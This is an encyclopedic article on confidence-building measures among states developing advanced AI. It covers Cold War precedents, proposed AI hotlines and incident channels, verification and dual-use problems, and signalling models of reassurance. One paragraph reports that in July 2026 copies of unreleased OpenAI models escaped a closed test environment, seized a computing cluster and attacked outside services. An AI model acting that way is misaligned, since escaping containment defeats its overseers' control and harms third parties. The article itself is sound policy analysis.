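# Confidence-building measures among states developing advanced AI

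## What confidence-building measures are and what problem they address

Confidence-building measures are steps that rival states take to reduce suspicion and the risk of accidents by sharing information, letting each other observe their activities or making promises. A government may announce a large military exercise weeks before it begins, or keep a direct line open to a government it distrusts. These measures are voluntary or politically rather than legally binding, and each side keeps its existing forces and technology. States developed most of the practice for Cold War armies and nuclear forces, and later extended it to biology, outer space and computer networks. In the 2020s researchers and some governments began to propose similar measures for advanced AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

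### A data centre and a security dilemma

When satellite images show a very large data centre being built in a rival country, analysts can estimate from the power lines and cooling plant how much electricity it will draw, and from that roughly how many chips it will hold. They cannot tell what the chips will be used for, because the building would look the same whether its purpose was commercial or military. The owner may want to rent out computing to businesses or run a chatbot for a hundred million customers. Or the rival's government may plan to use it to produce a model that gives its forces a lasting lead in cyberattack or military planning.

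A government that mistakes a rival's military AI project for a commercial one may find itself badly exposed, while the opposite mistake seems only to waste money. A cautious government therefore prepares for the worst, perhaps by building a bigger site or cutting off the rival's supply of chips. But the rival's project may have been commercial all along. The rival then sees a competitor arming itself for no apparent reason, and has grounds to prepare for the worst too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *Reality Check #1* (Ashford, 2021) warned of such "security spirals" between the United States and its rivals China and Russia, and argued that Washington had put too much into military buildup and too little into confidence-building measures.

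The way companies make AI models adds to the difficulty. In a training run, thousands of chips process large amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who copies those numbers, called the model weights, has the model, and the finished weights can be sent out of the building over a cable. "Compute" means computing capacity or the amount of calculation used, which engineers count in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 100 days at full speed. A hundred thousand such chips would need ten days. An analyst who knows the number of chips at a site can therefore calculate the largest training run it could support in a given time, but that number doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or serving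 customers.

Even the developer may not know everything its model can do. A model's abilities are not obvious once training ends and often come to light only in later testing, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by the AI company OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves are called evaluations. A government could therefore give its rival an honest account of a new model and still be wrong about the model's abilities.

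A government might also have to ask a company for information before sharing it with another state. A ministry may know much less about a training run in a private data centre than an army knows about the location of its own divisions. As of December 2026, the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are mainly American and Chinese. Shoker and colleagues concluded that, because companies build these models, many confidence-building measures for AI will have to involve them as well as governments.

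### Arms control and verification

States discussed confidence-building measures intensely during the Cold War but never agreed on a definition, according to Lachowski's (2004) history of the European measures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A workable definition is a voluntary or politically binding step that reduces a rival's uncertainty about a state's intentions or activities without placing verified limits on that state's capabilities.

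Most of the argument has been about that last clause. Arms control in the usual sense limits capability. A treaty might cap the number of tanks each side may own, whereas a confidence-building measure tells neighbours in advance when the tanks will be out on exercise. Lachowski uses "hard" arms control for limits on weapons and manpower and "soft" arms control for confidence building, which deals with what forces do. James Macintosh, an analyst writing in Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues' *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (1984), saw no good reason to exclude confidence building from arms control. He argued that if arms control covers whatever makes war less likely or less severe, it includes hotlines.

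Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would neither restrain AI innovation in either country nor shift the balance between them. The measures also include no means of enforcement or verification, so she judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. The distinction is partly about terminology, but it makes a large practical difference because a government can accept a hotline without giving up any lead it has, or thinks it has.

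Verification means checking by agreed means that a state is doing what it has promised or declared. An officer invited to a foreign exercise sees what the host chooses to show, while a treaty inspector counts tanks to check them against an agreed limit. In practice, confidence-building and verification overlap. Macintosh's definition requires "adequately verifiable evidence" that a feared threat is absent, and the European states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 on measures that they could verify. A confidence-building measure can therefore include checks, but it does not set a verified limit on what a state may have.

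Courts can't enforce voluntary measures, but states can still face political consequences for abandoning them. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas relates the view of specialists at the institute that voluntary practices create an expectation of compliance over time, and that states that drop them abruptly face stern political reactions.

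### From the 1955 proposals to Helsinki

The term "confidence-building measures" was in use by 1955, though writers usually trace it to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. That December, a committee of the UN General Assembly recommended a resolution urging states to give priority to "such confidence-building measures as" two recent plans (*Regulation, Limitation and Balanced Reduction of All Armed Forces and All Armaments*, 1955). President Eisenhower had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and inspect each other from the air, and the Soviet premier, Marshal Bulganin, had called for control posts at strategic centres. The Assembly approved the resolution by 56 votes to 7, according to Lodge's *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations*. Neither plan was carried out at the time. As Lachowski recounts, Moscow denounced Eisenhower's plan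 as an attempt to legitimise espionage, an objection that proposals for openness have faced ever since.

Thirty-five states, including the two superpowers, negotiated the *Helsinki Final Act* in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They undertook to notify one another of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead where possible, and to state the purpose, forces, area and likely dates. They also undertook to invite observers, on terms each host would set. The participants explained that armed conflict could grow out of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", above all where states "lack clear and timely information".

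Lachowski calls the 1975 measures extremely modest and notes that negotiators first included them to justify the word "security" in the conference's title. The Soviet Union insisted on describing them as voluntary, although the whole document was already voluntary. Later European agreements lowered the thresholds and added inspections, but the argument made in 1975, that states frighten each other when they lack timely information, has since been the standard case for such measures in every field.

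### The main types

By 1984 Macintosh had sorted about a hundred proposed measures into categories, and others have since sorted them differently. Most fall into four types.

| Type | What a state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Keeps a line or a named office open to a rival | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Information | Reports what it holds, spends or plans | Yearly data on biological research centres |
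| Notification and observation | Announces an activity beforehand, or lets outsiders watch it | Helsinki notices and observers at manoeuvres |
| Constraint | Promises to refrain from an act, or limits when, where or how it operates | A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first; limits on the number of large exercises |

Constraint measures resemble arms control, but they limit military activity rather than the size of the forces. For example, an army limited to a certain number of large exercises a year keeps all its divisions. Macintosh put pure declarations, such as a pledge of no first use, in a separate category and called that category controversial, because nobody can confirm a statement of good intent except by waiting to see whether the state breaks it.

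Governments have been more willing to share information than to accept limits on their military activity. *Confidence Building Measures*, a declassified NATO paper, defines the term broadly enough to include such constraints, but says the Allies deliberately left them out of their approach to the CSCE, whose documents would bind states only politically. Puscas likewise finds that constraints have been less common in multilateral settings than openness and cooperation, and have come mostly from bilateral or regional talks. Shoker and colleagues adapted the United Nations' list of categories to AI and grouped their proposals under communication, observation, cooperation and transparency, with no heading for constraint.

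"Cooperation" is the loosest of these labels and can include joint research, training and shared crisis centres. During the Cold War, Soviet writers defined confidence building even more broadly, counting almost any treaty, talks or exchange between countries.

### Misread intentions, accidents and surprise attack

The Helsinki measures dealt mainly with misread intentions. For example, one side holds an exercise, and the other mobilises because it mistakes the exercise for preparation to invade. Information and advance notice are the natural remedy, and they help more when repeated. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian scholar quoted by Macintosh, argued that regular notices let each side learn the other's normal pattern of activity, so that a real departure from it stands out. The data centre poses the same kind of problem, but nobody yet has a long record of normal activity to compare against.

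States cannot give advance notice of an accident, so accidents call for other tools. Shoker and colleagues, following the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, distinguish several ways AI could cause trouble that no government wanted. A system may malfunction. Leaders or operators may use a working system badly and so intensify a crisis, which is called inadvertent escalation. Or uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave may make the signals between states unclear, leading them into a conflict neither intended. In each case, someone has to explain quickly what happened, and the rival state needs a way to receive that explanation. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, observed that confidence-building measures were secondary to formal arms control during the Cold War and became the leading means of preventing accidental war in tense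 regions only after it ended.

Surprise attack is the hardest case because the suspicion may be correct. Macintosh conceded that confidence-building measures correct misperception only where nobody is planning aggression, and that an aggressor might use them to mask its preparations. In another of the 1984 papers, David Dewitt took the Middle East as his example, where Egypt's President Sadat had deliberately used limited war as a policy tool in 1973. Dewitt thought the measures would do little to prevent war where leaders still find it useful. The exception he allowed was that if a state breaks an arrangement it has been keeping, the breach warns the defender and gives it more time. This works for tank columns, which take days to assemble. It is less clear what would give such warning if a state trained a model in secret and first used it in an attack.

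### Procedure or process

Analysts have disagreed since the 1970s about why notification rules should make anyone feel safer, though diplomats could write the rules without settling that question. In 1977, Holst and his co-author Karen Melander defined confidence building as "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". On this view, the measures are procedures for supplying information. Holst and Melander thought them a minor supplement to what intelligence services already collect, but politically important because they can operate only if the observed state wants them to. Lynn Hansen dismissed talk of trust, writing that confidence building in Europe should reduce the opportunity to use force rather than produce "a warm and fuzzy feeling".

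Macintosh's 1984 paper challenged the literature's assumption that knowing more about an adversary calms people down, noting that hardly anyone had explained how. Misperception comes from habits of thought that facts do not easily change. An official who is sure the other side is hostile can read a punctual notice of manoeuvres as a cover story. Macintosh added that the prospects for such measures depend on what the rival is really like. He sketched four plausible pictures of the Soviet Union, ranging from a superior power waiting for its chance to a weaker one afraid of NATO. Only one favoured significant measures: rough military parity, exaggerated fear, no plan to attack, and leaders tired enough of the competition to try something new.

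By 1997 he had moved towards an answer in his monograph *Confidence Building in the Arms Control Process: A Transformation View*, which Canada's representative circulated to the Conference on Disarmament with Moher's *Letter Dated 4 August 1997*. On the process view, working out the measures together and following them can change how officials on each side see the other, and this matters more than the content of any single notice.

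*Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (Desjardins, 1996) argues that enthusiasts have oversold these measures, which require the same painstaking negotiation as other security agreements, are just as likely to fail, and deliver less. Desjardins also objected, in a passage quoted in a Stimson Center handbook (1998), to relabelling all sorts of state initiatives as confidence building, which shifted the emphasis from military security to cooperation for its own sake. This is a real weakness of the process view, because if every friendly meeting counts as confidence building, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

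Macintosh's objection is strongest against measures that work only if the rival believes them, such as an assurance that a new data centre is purely commercial. A rule requiring advance notice of exercises is useful even to a government that believes none of the notices, because an unannounced exercise then serves as a warning. Hostile governments can also still use a telephone line to exchange messages.

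## Measures proposed for AI since 2021 and where older designs do not fit

The first confidence-building measures that researchers proposed for AI concerned its military use. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) suggested that Cold War arrangements for sharing information could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. In 2021, Horowitz and Kahn argued that the Biden administration could cooperate with other countries to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American military leadership. Later proposals addressed general-purpose models built by companies, where outside observers have much less to look at.

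### From military AI to frontier models

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote the fullest early catalogue of confidence-building measures for AI, *AI and International Stability* (2021), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried that fear of falling behind would push armed forces to field AI systems before testing them properly. They also worried about autonomous ships and aircraft, which operate without a human directing each move. If one fires on another country's forces, that country may not know whether anyone meant it to.

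Some of the dozen or so proposed measures were familiar, such as talks between militaries, a code of conduct and Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments). Others were specific to AI. States could publish how they test military AI without publishing technical details, mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals, or keep them out of disputed areas. Nuclear powers could promise that a human would make every decision to launch nuclear weapons.

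Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", so that each side would know what to expect from the other's machines. They based the idea partly on prize law, the old rules for warships and privateers whose captains had to act largely on their own at sea. They thought the ideal rule was one a state would hurt itself by breaking. A government could also act alone, for example by announcing that its autonomous ships will never shoot first but will return fire. They listed drawbacks too. For instance, if states taught each other to test AI properly, each might face a rival whose weapons worked better.

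The workshop that Shoker and colleagues reported in 2023 dealt with foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Its proposed measures gave the companies that build these models a direct role. Companies could publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. They could also share test data, or join exercises in which people from several organisations probe a model for dangerous abilities. Other proposals included hotlines, incident sharing and labels for AI-generated content. A government might want such labels because of fakes like the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender.

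The participants acknowledged several limits. They could not settle whether an "incident" meant a model's new and dangerous ability, large-scale misuse of a model, or both. Compressing an image file can remove some of the marks that identify it as AI-made, and forgers can add marks to genuine content. System cards often describe a model before safety training. Outsiders usually can't obtain that version, so a foreign government would struggle to check the cards. None of the named authors worked at a Chinese institution, so the list gives little indication of what Beijing would accept.

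At a workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from every UN regional group to score a list of measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Publicly committing to write a national AI strategy, which commits a state to very little, had the highest acceptability (3.7) but scored only 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for high-risk uses, which might include keeping AI out of some of them, scored 3.6 for impact and 3.2 for acceptability. Regular talks between militaries scored well on both, with 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. Delegates found it more acceptable to fund training in the legal review of AI weapons (3.3) than to publish how their own states carry out such reviews (3.0).

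Most of these differences are small, and the scores reflect only the views of the states that attended. The workshop kept delegates' views anonymous, so nobody can tell from the results what the United States or China would accept. A new UN expert group on the subject received the lowest scores, 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating existing talks and that smaller delegations lacked the staff for additional ones.

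Some later writers also focused on military AI and looked to Europe for models. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, attributed deadlock in global talks partly to AI's mix of civilian and military uses, and turned to confidence-building measures as a way forward. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended adapting the European system of notices, inspections and data exchanges that grew out of Helsinki.

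Others have worried more about how fast frontier models improve. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations, two of them on international cooperation. It wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to draw up common guidelines for managing the risks of AI systems that do AI research, and to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would use. In the same report IFP recommends tighter export controls, which it thinks could raise America's compute advantage over China from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. Chinese officials who read both proposals might doubt that the dialogue was meant to reassure them.

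The United States and China took up one of the older ideas in September 2026. Before President Xi's state visit, their economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

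### The measures compared

| Measure | Who tells what to whom | Uncertainty it reduces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | One government tells another what happened and whether anyone intended it | Whether an event was an accident or an attack | The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up |
| Incident sharing | Companies or governments report failures and near misses to a common body | Which failures are likely, and how serious they are | Public databases exist; one devoted to international security is a proposal |
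| Autonomous incidents agreement | Militaries tell each other how their autonomous craft will behave | Whether a machine's action was deliberate | Proposed |
| Marking of autonomous craft | A military shows nearby forces how autonomous a craft is | Whether a human is in control | Proposed |
| Openness about military testing | A defence ministry tells the public how it tests and approves AI | Whether a rival is fielding unsafe systems | Some national policies are public, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons |
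| Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear powers tell each other that people will make the decision | Whether a machine could start a nuclear war | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024 |
| System cards | Companies tell the public what a model is for and how it did in tests | What a model can do | Leading companies publish them |
| Content labels | Companies and governments tell viewers where an image or recording came from | Whether a message or video is genuine | An industry standard exists; use by governments in diplomacy is a proposal |
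| Common risk guidelines | The United States and China tell each other how they would manage rapid AI progress | Whether a rival is taking the risks seriously | Proposed for the dialogue that the two governments scheduled for November 2026 |
| Cooperation between national AI institutes | Institutes tell each other how they test models and manage risks | Whether one country's results mean the same as another's | A network exists, but China is not a member |

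A company or government acting alone can carry out most of the measures already in use. The exceptions are the September channel and the nuclear statement, which both required the two presidents to agree.

### Telling military from civilian use

The older measures mostly dealt with government-owned troops, ships and missiles that observers can see and count. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to judge how much that matters. They note that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. They explain the difference by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

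The two uses are hard to tell apart when they look alike, are made in the same way, are deployed in similar places, or can be quickly converted from one to the other. A state then needs more monitoring to detect cheating. The second factor determines how much that monitoring reveals. An inspector who examines a technology with many uses learns more about the host's other activities, so the host has more to lose.

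Battleships carried heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But they stand apart from the rest of the economy, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing much else. Satellites were hard to judge, and inspecting them could expose much more. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems the "dead zone". In their survey of 24 weapons technologies, arms control failed for almost every technology in it.

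They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and their tests suggest two reasons. A model that plans military operations is a file of numbers, like a model that answers customers' questions, and a developer may train both on the same chips. Adapting a civilian model for military use may take only new instructions or a little more training. AI is also spreading through many products and weapons, so a state that opened one system to inspection might expose methods it uses in many others.

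*Dual Use Deception* is about treaties that limit weapons, however, and only part of its argument applies to confidence-building measures. A treaty is at risk of failing if neither side can tell whether the other is cheating. A hotline sets no limit to cheat on, and advance notice can help even if it leaves a rival only slightly better informed. Confusion between military and civilian use therefore does less damage to these measures. The fear of giving away secrets still applies, although a government that volunteers information can choose what to leave out, and its rival will know this.

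*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more hopeful, even about limits. It rejects a total ban on military AI as unworkable but argues that states could ban particular uses, provided they agreed clearly on what the ban covered and could verify compliance. Vaynman and Volpe, however, think states would refuse the access that verification requires.

### Copies, companies and speed

A list of tanks is informative because each tank can be in only one place at a time. Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. IFP judges that AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced state-backed thieves from taking their weights. A government could therefore declare in good faith that one company holds a certain model when a copy is already running abroad.

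Private ownership also makes accidents harder to explain. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If the target had been a foreign ministry, its officials would have seen an attack coming from an American company and might have called colleagues in Washington who knew no more than they did. Shoker and colleagues argue that reassurance in general faces the same difficulty, because officials can't easily vouch for abilities they don't know exist within their own borders.

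AI also changes much faster than the forces covered by earlier agreements. An exercise with 25,000 troops, the Helsinki threshold, had much the same military significance ten years later. By contrast, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, according to IFP. If two states set a notification threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would have to announce any training run above that size in advance. At that rate of decline, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would not have to announce it.

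Yearly reports would have a similar problem. IFP cites measurements by the research organisation METR in which the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the newest models would handle tasks more than three times as long by the next report. Puscas notes that critics of the yearly declarations on biological research have warned that the forms may not keep up with the science.

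### Chips, electricity and company reports

The hardware used to train AI models is easier to detect than the models themselves. IFP cites an Electric Power Research Institute projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of 4 to 14 large nuclear reactors, a demand that would be hard for any country to hide. IFP recommends that the US agency responsible for export controls keep a registry of AI chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without a rival's help.

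Governments can also require companies to report. IFP urges Congress to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. The US government already has a 30-day early access programme, which gives defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use a new model. A government can therefore learn what companies are building, but other governments would still have to decide whether to believe what it tells them.

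These replies make AI look more like nuclear technology, where peaceful and military work are hard to tell apart but both depend on physical material that inspectors can count. AI still differs on Vaynman and Volpe's second test, because an inspector in a data centre might learn about the business of thousands of customers, while a nuclear inspector learns little about the rest of a country's economy.

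The chips may also be in another country. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service. A count of chips in China would have missed them, and even a complete count would not show what the chips were used for. Shoker and colleagues add that better algorithms, further training of existing models and openly available models weaken attempts to prevent misuse by controlling hardware.

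### Which measures carry over

Emergency channels need the least redesign, because states can use them without counting anything or separating military from civilian use. The main change is that the office answering a call about AI may need to get facts from a private company within hours, whereas officers on a naval hotline can call their own ships. Both governments would also need some shared idea of what counts as an incident.

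Rules of behaviour also carry over to AI when machines operate in the open. Horowitz and Scharre note that outsiders can't read an autonomous ship's code but can judge from its behaviour whether it keeps to agreed rules. Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control similarly concludes that, for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. But states would discover a breach only after the damage was done. Such rules are also weaker in computer networks. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often prefer certain tools there because victims can't easily trace them.

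Marking autonomous craft is less promising because the owner could change a drone's software without changing the painted mark. By contrast, a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath is displaying the weapons themselves.

Reports about procedure should remain useful for years. A defence ministry can explain how it tests AI, or which officials must approve a new weapon, without revealing much about the weapon. That also makes these reports weak evidence of what the ministry is building. A rival would learn more from reports about a model's abilities, but these need revising whenever the model changes and must rest on tests that an outsider can repeat.

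Advance notices and visits need the most redesign. A notice would have to count compute instead of troops, use a threshold that states revise often, and cover computing rented abroad. A visitor to a data centre would see rows of servers that look the same whatever they are running. To learn more than satellite images show, the visitor would have to test a model or examine records of what the chips had done.

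Some promises of restraint are easier to monitor than others. If two states agreed to keep autonomous ships out of a disputed strait, a patrol boat or satellite could spot a violation, though either government might reject the agreement for fear of seeming to weaken its territorial claim. A promise not to train models for cyberattack would be harder to monitor because a state could break it inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and the other state would probably not find out until someone used the model.

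## When a reassuring signal is believed

A government that can't check a rival's promise, such as one not to train models for cyberattack, has to judge how likely the promise is to be sincere and how much it would lose by being wrong. A sincere rival has to convince the government that it doesn't intend to attack or exploit it, which is called reassurance. Political scientists study both problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Andrew Kydd developed the best-known model in work published in 2000 and 2005. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains the model and tests it on human players.

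### Trust as a probability

Kydd assumes that each state is either trustworthy or exploitative. If its rival cooperates, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate too, while an exploitative state prefers to take advantage. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being trustworthy.

With AI, "holding back" might mean keeping new models out of offensive military programmes, and "racing" might mean putting them in as fast as possible. A trustworthy state would rank the four outcomes as follows, using illustrative values.

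| Outcome for a trustworthy state | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | R | 10 |
| It races while the rival holds back | T | 8 |
| Both race | P | 4 |
| It holds back while the rival races | S | 0 |

An exploitative state puts T above R, so if the two states meet only once it will race whatever the other does. Suppose a trustworthy state believes with probability p that its rival is trustworthy and will hold back. If it holds back too, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it races, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when p(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to:

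p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what the state loses by holding back against an exploitative rival, and R − T is what it gains by holding back with a trustworthy one. With the values in the table, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 2), or 2/3. Two trustworthy states that each see a 50% chance that the other is trustworthy will therefore both race and end up with 4, although each could have had 10, which is an example of the security dilemma. The threshold rises as the worst outcome gets worse. If being exploited were worth −8 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival was trustworthy before holding back.

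Suppose the rival makes a gesture, such as cancelling a military AI project, that trustworthy states make 90% of the time and exploitative states 40% of the time. A government that began with a 0.50 probability that its rival is trustworthy should raise it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 0.69, which is just enough for it to hold back. A government that began at 0.40 would reach only 0.60 and would keep racing. If the rival could have made the gesture and didn't, a government that began at 0.50 should lower its estimate to 0.14.

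### What a signal has to cost

A gesture reassures other states only if exploitative states make it less often than well-intentioned ones do. Exploitative states can easily make statements that require no sacrifice, so game theorists call such statements cheap talk and treat them as weak evidence of intention. A costly signal is a statement or act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

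A signal is "too expensive" for an exploitative state if sending it would lose the state more than it gains from being believed. Suppose, with the same illustrative values, that a state that sends the signal is believed and its rival then holds back. A trustworthy state moves from mutual racing, worth 4, to mutual restraint, worth 10, so it gains 6. If an exploitative state values mutual racing at 5 and exploiting its rival at 9, it gains only 4. A signal that takes 5 from its sender therefore separates the two types, because only the trustworthy state is better off sending it.

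However, if an exploitative state values exploitation at 50, it would give up as much as 45 to be believed. A trustworthy state would still give up no more than 6, so an exploitative state would also be willing to send any signal that a trustworthy state would.

In Kydd's model, states signal that they are trustworthy by taking a risk. They play two rounds, and a state that cooperates in the first risks a loss if its rival is exploitative. If very little is at stake in that round, an exploitative state will cooperate too, hoping to cheat later when more is at stake. If too much is at stake, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. Kydd showed that there is always some range of stakes between these at which only trustworthy states cooperate, however little the two sides trust each other at the start. The less they trust each other, the smaller the stakes in the first round need to be.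 He applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who made largely unilateral withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s that an expansionist Soviet leader would have avoided.

Confidence-building measures could therefore serve as first rounds, but many may require too little of a state to work this way. An exploitative state also wants to avoid accidental war, so its agreement to a hotline is weak evidence of its intentions.

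Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. Each player had either trustworthy or exploitative payoffs, worth up to a dollar in the second round, and knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy. Kydd's mechanism did operate, since the share of cooperative signals that came from trustworthy players was under 60% at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players did best at intermediate stakes.

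But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. The payoffs made cooperation worthwhile if the chance that a partner was trustworthy was above 1/2, so players told that this chance was 2/3 should have cooperated without further evidence. Yet pairs of trustworthy players in this group both cooperated in the second round at most 54% of the time. When the chance was 1/3, such pairs failed to cooperate in 60–80% of cases, even at intermediate stakes. Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified, which cost them money. In one high-trust condition, players earned an average of 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by refusing.

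The behavior of students playing for small sums is weak evidence of how cabinets would behave. Officials might reason more carefully, and they would have more to lose and no experimenter to tell them the odds. Still, the experiment suggests that a signal may have to be much stronger than Kydd's calculation requires, especially between governments that already distrust each other.

### Four kinds of cost

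Signals can carry costs other than risk. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies these costs by whether the state incurs them now or later, and whether the amount depends on what it does next. Earlier work had recognised only two of the four combinations, sunk costs and tied hands. One act can involve several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend that ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

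Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities |
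| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost through its later actions | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Some of these examples are weak evidence of good intentions. A government planning to exploit its rivals would also want well-tested models that its engineers understand, so it would probably pay for the laboratories anyway. Chip accounting is more promising, because a state with a secret military programme has more to lose from it.

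Quek also ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable when they were high, but only reducible costs did when they were low.

Quek's respondents were judging threats, and promises of restraint may be harder to make credible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a leader who sincerely makes a public threat to fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on it, but one who sincerely gives up weapons leaves the country weaker against everyone else. Hard-line voters may also not mind if a leader breaks a promise to an adversary. According to Yoder, experiments have found that the public punishes broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

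### Promises from a state that may become dominant

The example in which exploitation was worth 50 is close to the case that worries Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) considers what would happen if other governments came to believe that AI was about to give the United States decisive superiority, meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such superiority is possible, but a government that feared for its survival might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not use such superiority to threaten other states' existence.

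The model is an adaptation of a standard signalling game. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gains superiority and decides whether to exploit it. Each side loses c if there is a war. The United States would gain V from using its superiority if it is exploitative, and nothing if it is trustworthy.

Sunk costs do not separate the two types in this game. A trustworthy state that persuades its rival to wait avoids a war and so saves c. An exploitative state saves c and also stands to gain V, so it has more reason to send the signal, and any cost high enough to deter it would deter the trustworthy state too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise. In the earlier example, a fixed cost of 5 separated the types only because the trustworthy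 state had more to gain from being believed.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they depend on what the state does later. If breaking the promise costs at least V, even an exploitative state will keep it. The rival then needs to know only that the state wouldn't gain from exploitation, whichever type it is.

The difficulty is making the penalty large enough, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may look small to a state that has become far richer and stronger. Damage to its reputation may hardly matter if it no longer needs other countries' goodwill. Yoder describes an earlier version of this problem. In the early 2000s China cooperated with US-led institutions, but American observers could learn little from this, because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was still growing stronger.

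Patell and Guest's most concrete answer is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The cost would be reducible, since the United States could keep using the chips as long as it kept its promise. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

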